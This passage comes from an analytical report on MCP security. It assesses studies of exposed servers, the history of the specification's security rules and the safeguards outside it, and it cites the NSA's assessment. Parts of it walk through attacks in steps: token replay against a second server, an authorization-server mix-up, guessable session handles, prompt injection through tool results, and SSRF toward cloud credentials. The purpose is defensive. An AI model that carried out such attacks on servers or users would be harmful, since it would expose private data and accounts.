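About 70% of these servers had no OAuth, but only 41% had no login at all. The other 29% used a fixed token or API key, which is usually weaker than OAuth but still keeps out anyone without it. Padilla's 91.8% also counts servers without OAuth, so it includes servers that use keys. He later calls it the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which blurs the difference between having no OAuth and having no login.

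His sample also pushed the figure up. He confirmed 640 live servers but tested only 414, and those he left out included servers that rejected every probe. For ethical reasons, he tested only servers reachable without authentication. In one of his scans, on 21 July 2026, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials.

Zhou and colleagues' percentages may be skewed because they removed duplicates only by network address. A company running ten copies of one server could be counted ten times. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates. Nobody knows whether servers without a login have as many duplicates. If they have fewer, the true share without a login is higher than 41%.

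### When an open server is a problem

Some servers, such as those for weather forecasts, are open on purpose. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

One server, which a company had built for its staff to look up customers, was a serious exception. The company had mistakenly put it online without a login, so anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of their selection, so this case can't be used to calculate a rate.

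A tool's capabilities matter more than whether its server requires a login. Padilla found 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's computer without requiring a login. He counted tools rather than servers, and one server can have many such tools. He identified them mainly by names and descriptions such as "run_command", and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some of the tools may have run in a sandbox where an attacker could do little damage.

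Padilla also confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the developers. In one case, he sent a short piece of database code to a server that searched documents, and a much larger reply showed that the server had run it. In another, he asked a server to fetch an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla concluded that the credentials were within reach, but a failed connection can also cause a long delay, and he deliberately didn't retrieve anything. In either case, the server was flawed because it tried to fetch the address.

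Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. (This is unrelated to Knostic's 119.) The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved how the server registers new clients. For example, some servers let anyone register a client and choose where login codes are sent. An attacker could register a client that sent the codes to their own website, then persuade a user to approve it.

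These attacks usually need a victim to open a link and approve a request, so a flaw alone doesn't usually give an attacker access. All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but this doesn't show that every MCP server with OAuth has one. The 119 are only 5% of the 2,428 with OAuth, and the researchers couldn't test 316 others because of strict company access controls. Those 316 may well have been better protected.

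### Servers that disappeared

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. He attributes this to developers who put servers online for short experiments, on laptops or free hosting services, without a security review.

The count may depend as much on the scanner as on the servers. In the three days before 21 July, the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464, and the number of live servers can hardly have tripled in that time. If technical factors could raise the count that much, they could also lower it. A server that was briefly offline or blocking the scanner would also count as missing.

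The servers that Padilla had rated as critical were more likely than the others to stay online. Of the 464 servers, 41 had that rating, and only nine of those (22%) had gone offline. Attackers have less time to find a short-lived experiment, so the servers that remain online deserve more attention than the average one.

### From 9% to 92%

According to a widely repeated statistic, the risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten used together. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the figures to an analysis by Golan Yosef of the security company Pynt. Enkrypt AI repeated the 92% figure as the probability of a successful exploit.

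Independent risks alone don't produce this result. If each server independently had a 9% chance of being exploitable, the chance that at least one of ten was exploitable would be 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%.

The rest of the increase can come from combinations of servers that are safe alone. The figure appears to count set-ups that can both take in untrusted text and do something sensitive, such as run code or read private files. If 22% of servers take in untrusted text, 41% can do something sensitive, and the two abilities are unrelated, then about 9% of servers have both. But in a set of ten, the two abilities can come from different servers. The chance that at least one server takes in untrusted text is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92%, and at least one can almost certainly do something sensitive, so the chance that the set has both abilities is about 91%.

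These percentages are invented to fit Pynt's 92% figure, which Pynt may have calculated differently. But they show it is plausible that an attack is possible in principle in 92% of ten-server combinations. That isn't the chance that someone with ten servers will suffer an attack, which also depends on how often attackers try, whether the model follows their instructions and whether the user approves the call. Users also don't pick their servers at random. Someone with ten servers for internal databases may have none that reads text from strangers.

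### Whether anything changed between 2025 and 2026

The figures for live servers don't show a trend, because the three studies found their servers in different ways and counted different things. All 119 servers in Knostic's study were open in July 2025, 41% of those in a study Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 had no login, and 92% of those in Padilla's study had no OAuth in July 2026. Security can't have improved that much and then worsened so sharply within weeks.

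The code scans are also hard to compare. The similarity between Hasan and colleagues' 7.2% and Kraishan's 7.6% is a coincidence. Hasan and colleagues applied SonarQube's general rules to a set of fairly popular projects, while Kraishan applied MCP-specific rules to a registry where the median server has one star.

The two most comparable studies, Li and Gao's in 2025 and Kraishan's in 2026, don't establish that suspicious tool descriptions became less common. Both searched for key phrases in tool descriptions from public code. Li and Gao found 18 in 31,058, and Kraishan found none in 4,238. At the 2025 rate, Kraishan would have expected to find only two or three, with about a 9% chance of finding none. The official registry may also attract fewer teaching examples than the unofficial ones, which could explain some of the difference.

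GitHub keeps the old versions of most projects, so researchers could make a better comparison without waiting for new data. They could run one scanner on each server's code as it stood in mid-2025 and again in mid-2026, and check a sample of the findings from both years by hand. This wouldn't work for live servers, because nobody can now test how a server was set up in July 2025.

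## Security rules and safeguards, and when they arrived

The maintainers name each version of the MCP specification after a date and keep the old versions online, so anyone can check which security rules existed at a given time. Developers had to build a rule into their software before it could protect anyone, so its date is the earliest it could have taken effect. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one.

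| Version | Days after launch | Main security changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | 0 (launch on the 25th) | Written principles on consent and privacy, but no rules for logging in |
| 26 March 2025 | 121 | Logins through OAuth, and labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| 18 June 2025 | 205 | Tokens tied to one server, and a page of security advice |
| 25 November 2025 | 365 | Web addresses as identities for clients, and requests for extra permissions only when a task needs them |
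| 28 July 2026 | 610 | Checks on which service issued a login code, and no more sessions |

### Principles without requirements

At launch, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) included the principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But it also explains that "must" creates a requirement only in capital letters, and every "must" in the safety principles is in lower case. The advice on putting the principles into practice uses a capitalised "SHOULD". A developer could therefore release an application that ran tools without asking and still comply with the specification.

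In this version, the maintainers also admitted that MCP couldn't enforce its own principles. They did so before OpenAI or Google adopted the protocol, and repeated the admission a year later.

### The case for starting with local servers

Soria Parra defends the missing login rules by saying that MCP began with local servers, which run under the user's own account, so a separate login would add little. Stack Overflow's article compares this to sending a request with curl, a common command-line program, which usually doesn't require a separate login.

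A remote server receives requests from strangers, so it needs another way to identify who sent them. The maintainers chose OAuth, but Soria Parra said in the Stack Overflow podcast that it was "not very great" for parts of the job. OAuth is mostly designed for programs that have been set up to work together in advance. For example, a company that lets a calendar app into its accounts has usually registered that app beforehand. MCP is supposed to let any client connect to any server, so the maintainers had to extend OAuth, and later versions of MCP include much of that work.

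This is a reasonable explanation for why the login rules took several revisions, but it's less convincing on why the first version had none, because that version already described how to reach servers over HTTP. The maintainers replaced this method in the March 2025 revision, which also introduced OAuth, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. For four months, developers had official instructions for running a remote server but none for checking who was using it. The gap probably exposed few people at first, since Claude Desktop could connect only to local servers.

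The local-first argument also doesn't address malicious local servers. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the November 2025 revision, released a year after launch, added a call for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server.

The current Model Context Protocol security guidance requires a client that offers one-click server installation to show the user the whole command and wait for approval before running it. The guidance recommends but does not require running the server in a sandbox.

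The designers were also cautious about adding finer permissions. In the Latent Space interview, a host asked about limiting an assistant to certain types of email or to emails with a particular person. The designers saw a potential need but wanted a practical example that the existing rules couldn't handle before adding anything. In November 2025 they told clients to request only the permissions a task needs. However, if a server doesn't specify those permissions, the client should request every permission on the server's published list. A developer who publishes a long list will therefore still get broad access from users who click "allow".

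### A token for one service, presented to another

A client sends a token with each request to show that a user has granted it access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the first set of OAuth rules, required servers to validate tokens but didn't explicitly tell them to check which server a token was meant for.

Suppose a company uses one login service for two MCP servers. Service A provides the lunch menu and service B provides payslips. Alice connects her assistant to the lunch server, and an attacker who has broken into that server copies her token. Without any check on the token's destination, the attack could go like this:

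1. Alice's client had asked the login service for a token. The token contains her name and an expiry time, with a digital signature from the login service.
2. The attacker sends the token to the payslip server and asks for Alice's payslips.
3. The payslip server checks the signature and the expiry time. Both are valid, so it returns the payslips.

The June 2025 revision tied each token to one server, which changes the outcome:

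1. Alice's client names the lunch server in its request, in a field called `resource`, and the login service records that name in the token.
2. The attacker sends the token to the payslip server, as before.
3. The payslip server looks for its own name in the token, finds the lunch server's name instead and refuses the request.

The attacker can still use the token to read the lunch menu until it expires.

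Binding also protects against malicious servers, which is the reason the maintainers gave for it in the Model Context Protocol list of changes. A malicious server could direct Alice's client to the company's real login service, receive the resulting token and try it on the payslip server. With binding, the token would name the malicious server, so the payslip server would reject it. The June revision also prohibited servers from passing a client's token on to another service, which might wrongly treat the token as proof that the server had already checked the request.

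For binding to work, the client must name the server, the login service must record the name, and the server must check it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that binding works only when the login service supports it. If the login service ignores the `resource` field, a strict payslip server would have to reject Alice's own tokens too, and its developer might be tempted to remove the check.

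WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, wrote that developers still widely omitted both the `resource` field and the server's check in September 2026. Both had been required for 15 months by then.

Binding tokens to a particular server wouldn't have stopped the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, because the agent used a valid token at the server it was meant for. Most of the login rules likewise establish who is making a request and what that person may do, but not whether a stranger's text prompted it.

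### Proving which client is asking

A login service must also identify the application requesting access, so it can show the user a name and return the login code to the right place. The early OAuth rules recommended dynamic registration, in which a new application submits a description of itself and automatically receives an identity. This is convenient, but the login service relies entirely on that description, so an attacker can register under the name of a well-known assistant.

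In November 2025 the maintainers recommended a different method, in which the client's identity is a secure web address, such as `https://example.com/client.json`. The client's developer publishes a document there listing the client's name and the addresses that may receive login codes. The login service fetches this document and sends codes only to those addresses. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal, trust comes from the client's domain. An attacker can copy the client's name but can't normally change a file on the real developer's website.

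An attacker can still publish a valid document on a website with a similar name and hope the user doesn't notice. The method also protects desktop applications less well, because they often receive the code at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer". Another program on the same computer could present the real application's public document and try to collect the code. The maintainers acknowledge that the documents alone can't prevent this, and they advise login services to show an extra warning.

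The new method also creates another opportunity for server-side request forgery, the flaw that Stanciuc reported at five organisations. The login service has to fetch an address supplied by an unknown client, and an attacker can supply an address inside the company's network. The security guidance recommends the well-known precaution of blocking such addresses, but every login service that adopts the method has to implement it correctly.

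### Whether a login is now mandatory

The MCP specification does not require servers to have a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and all three earlier versions of the OAuth rules state that "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations." Implementations that support authorization over HTTP "SHOULD" follow the rules. Hyrax (2026) contradicts the specification by stating that the November 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for servers that use HTTP.

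The rules also contain dozens of capitalised "MUST"s, which may explain the confusion, but these apply only if a developer chooses to support authorization. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that a remote server that requires no authentication complies with the specification. About 41% of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no login.

The maintainers could have required a login only for servers that handle private data or make changes. The rule would have been hard to enforce automatically, because a protocol can't detect which servers those are, but customers and auditors could have used it to reject unsafe products. Without such a rule, a company that buys a server that complies with the specification can't assume it has a login.

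### What the July 2026 revision fixed

Some clients use several login services, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to hand over a login code that an honest service issued:

1. The user starts logging in to a malicious server, and the client opens the attacker's login service.
2. The attacker's service redirects the user's browser to an honest login service, where the user approves the request.
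3. The honest service returns a code to the client.
4. The client assumes the code came from the attacker's service and sends it there to exchange it for a token.
5. The attacker uses the code to get into the user's account with the honest service.

Under the July 2026 rules, the honest service should include its own name with the code in step 3. The client must compare that name with the name of the service it chose in step 1. The names differ, so the client stops before step 4.

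The maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that this "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole", but it does so only if the honest service includes its name, which the rules recommend but don't require. If the name is missing and the login service had not advertised that it would send one, the client goes ahead as before. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

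The same revision ended support for sessions. Previously, a client and a server opened a connection by exchanging messages, and the server could issue a session number for the client to attach to later requests. Now each request contains everything the server needs to process it. This makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can answer any request.

### New risks in the same revision

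Hyrax warned that dropping sessions creates a security gap unless developers also check credentials on every request. A server that checked the user's login once and then relied on the session ID would have nothing to check on later requests.

The warning is useful for developers who built their servers that way, but the protocol had never endorsed that design. Since March 2025, the rules had required clients that use authorization to send it with every HTTP request, even within one session, so a server that followed the rules wouldn't lose a safeguard in July 2026.

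Servers that need to remember something between requests now give the model a "handle", such as a shopping cart number, which the model includes in later tool calls. If a server numbers its carts in order, an attacker who is given cart 1042 can ask for cart 1043. Unless the server checks who owns that cart, the attacker can read or change another customer's order. The security guidance tells servers to verify each request and not to accept a handle as proof of identity. It also recommends making handles hard to guess and storing each one under the user's identity.

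The maintainers consider the handle's visibility to the model an advantage, because the model can pass the handle between tools. But a prompt injection might cause the model to reveal anything it can see, including the handle. A server that checks who owns the handle would still be safe, because a stolen handle would not work from another account.

The revision also requires clients to put the name of the requested tool in a header, a short label sent with each HTTP request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate says that a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers, can now direct traffic by reading these labels without inspecting the full message. An attacker could write "search" in the header and "delete" in the message. The new version defines an error for headers that don't match, but a gateway that reads only the header can't detect the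 mismatch, so the server has to catch it.

The maintainers also deprecated some older features, meaning they advise against new uses and plan to remove them. One is sampling, which Maloyan and Namiot used in some of their attacks. Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, so sampling will stay in the protocol until at least July 2027. This gives developers time to adapt, but attackers can keep using the old features wherever hosts still support them.

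The July 2026 changelog for the Model Context Protocol includes no requirement for hosts to compare a tool's new description with the one the user approved. The revision lets clients opt in to notifications when a tool list changes, but the server sends them, so a malicious server can leave them out.

### Safeguards outside the specification

Companies and users can add protections of their own. Each one works against some of the attacks seen since 2025 and misses others:

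| Safeguard | An attack it can stop | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a tool's description | The WhatsApp rug pull | postmark-mcp, whose description never changed |
| Pinning a server's code | The harmful update to postmark-mcp | A change to a remote server, whose code the user never receives |
| Scanning descriptions | The fake addition tool | The planted GitHub issue, which arrived in a tool's result |
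| Sandboxing a local server | A fake server that steals browser passwords | The WhatsApp attack, which sent data out through a trusted server |
| A gateway | Calls to tools the company has blocked | The GitHub attack, if the company allows the tools it used |
| A list of approved servers | The fake cryptocurrency tools | Asana's leak, which came from the company's genuine server |

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of a text, called a hash, when the user approves the text, and comparing it with a new hash each time after that. As a simplified example, number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and add them up. The description "Sends an email to the recipient" gives 283. If an attacker changes "recipient" to "archive", the total is 250. The numbers don't match, so the host blocks the tool until the user has reviewed the new text.

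An attacker could easily choose other words that also add up to 283. Real systems therefore use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint should also cover the names and descriptions of a tool's inputs, because the model reads those too.

Pinning doesn't check whether the original text was safe. If the user approves a poisoned description, the check will pass as long as the description doesn't change. Honest developers also improve their descriptions, and users who see frequent warnings about harmless edits may start approving changes without reading them.

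Soria Parra recommends that IT departments keep a list of trusted servers and verify them with hashes, which pin the program instead of its description. This would have blocked the harmful version of postmark-mcp on any computer where the company had approved only an earlier version. It would also delay security fixes until someone approved them.

Scanners search for problems before an attack or while a server is running. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which Hasan and colleagues used in 2025, reads tool descriptions. The NSA names four others (MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity). It recommends that organisations use such tools to search their own networks for MCP servers that have no login, have known flaws or were installed without permission. It also advises repeating the scans because servers may change the network ports they use.

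Sandboxes could have protected users from the start, because the ones the NSA recommends (AppContainers on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux) are all older than MCP. They can stop a weather server from opening SSH keys. But an email server still needs access to email, and a sandbox can't distinguish a message the user wanted from one an attacker requested.

Separating servers from each other would address some of the remaining attacks. Soria Parra said in March 2026 that working groups were discussing stricter rules for sensitive data. Under one rule, a client connected to a server with healthcare data would have to guarantee that no other MCP server was connected. This would prevent a second server from receiving the records or planting instructions about them. It wouldn't stop an attack that needs only one server, as was possible with the GitHub server.

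Gateways became popular partly because OAuth was hard to implement. Soria Parra describes a common arrangement in which employees log in once through a central gateway, and the servers behind it have no logins of their own. Those servers are much easier to build, but anyone who gets into the internal network may be able to reach them directly and use them without logging in. A gateway also can't check a local server that exchanges messages directly with a host on an employee's laptop. Security proxies designed for MCP inspect the traffic between servers and clients, but the NSA considers them limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

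OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web application risks, has also started a Top 10 for MCP. The list can help developers decide what to check, but it doesn't block attacks by itself.

### How many applications ask first

Few studies measure how often developers use safeguards on the host side. The best evidence comes from Majeed and colleagues, who examined the code of 1,723 open-source host applications on GitHub, collected up to June 2026. They looked for three kinds of control:

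| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Records at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Stops and asks the user before a tool runs | 37.2% |

The other 62.8% had no way to ask for approval, so the model could run any enabled tool without it. The launch specification had called for consent before every tool call more than a year and a half earlier. A fifth of the applications (20.0%) neither asked for approval nor had a list of enabled tools, and 3.5% had none of the three controls.

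NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and only records it, while ChatMCP opens a window that the user can't dismiss without allowing or cancelling the call.

An AI model, GPT-5 mini, did most of the sorting. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.3% of cases for 50 applications and 96.5% for another 30, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the low figure for approval. The researchers counted an approval step only when the code clearly showed one, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

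The choice of applications is the more serious limitation. The sample excludes closed products such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT, which ask for approval by default in at least some cases. About a fifth of the applications were developer tools for building or testing AI systems, and another tenth managed servers without dealing directly with users. Approval windows may be less useful in both groups. The study also gives an application with ten stars the same weight as one with thousands of users, so it can't be used to calculate how many people had this protection.

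An approval step in the code doesn't guarantee that a person reviews each call, either. One application in the study, 5ire, lets users allow a tool permanently.

The high figure for record-keeping seems to conflict with the NSA's finding that many MCP implementations keep few logs or none, probably because the two measure different things. Majeed and colleagues counted an application if it recorded any part of the process, such as a failed connection. The NSA wants records that would let an investigator reconstruct what happened, including the exact inputs of every call and who made it.

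### The NSA's judgement

In May 2026, after four of the five versions had appeared, the NSA concluded that MCP's proliferation "has outpaced the development of its security model". The NSA's main reason was that the protocol still left most security decisions to developers. The rules didn't require a server to link a session to a person, and they offered no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, such as being allowed to read records but not delete them. MCP also had no built-in signatures to show that nobody had altered or replayed a message.

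The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which also had a flexible and "underspecified" design. This gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocol safely. Soria Parra, by contrast, points out that HTTP, the web's basic protocol, doesn't show users which websites to trust, and he doubts that MCP could provide similar guidance without a central authority. He adds that even the certificates websites use to prove their identity don't show whether the owner is honest.

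Both comparisons are fair, but they concern different problems. A protocol can't guarantee that a server's developer is honest, but it can require a login, a signature or a warning when a description changes, and these safeguards are closer to what the NSA found missing.

Some of the NSA's criticisms are less accurate. It wrote that the core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no mandatory rules for managing tokens over their lifetime. The June 2025 version did require login services to regularly replace the long-lived tokens of certain clients, though only where a developer had chosen to support authorization. The agency also argued that MCP reverses the usual pattern in which clients request data from servers. This is true of features such as sampling, where the server makes the request, but not of ordinary tool calls, where the client does.

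The maintainers changed that part of the design two months later. Under the July 2026 rules, a server can ask the user or the model for something only while answering a client's request. The revision did less to improve record-keeping. It deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and referred developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracking what programs do, so each developer still decides what to record.

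The NSA advises using local servers for private data. A local server can keep that data from going to an outside company, but without a sandbox it usually has access to everything else in the user's account. The agency also recommends sandboxes, and an organisation that used a local server without one could replace one risk with another.

The NSA's report is an expert assessment of the protocol's design and of known attacks. Its authority comes from the agency's experience with computer security, and its specific points about missing rules are easy to check against the specification. The word "outpaced" has less support, because the report doesn't measure adoption or the progress of security, compare the growth in use with the dates of the safeguards, or estimate how many organisations lacked them.
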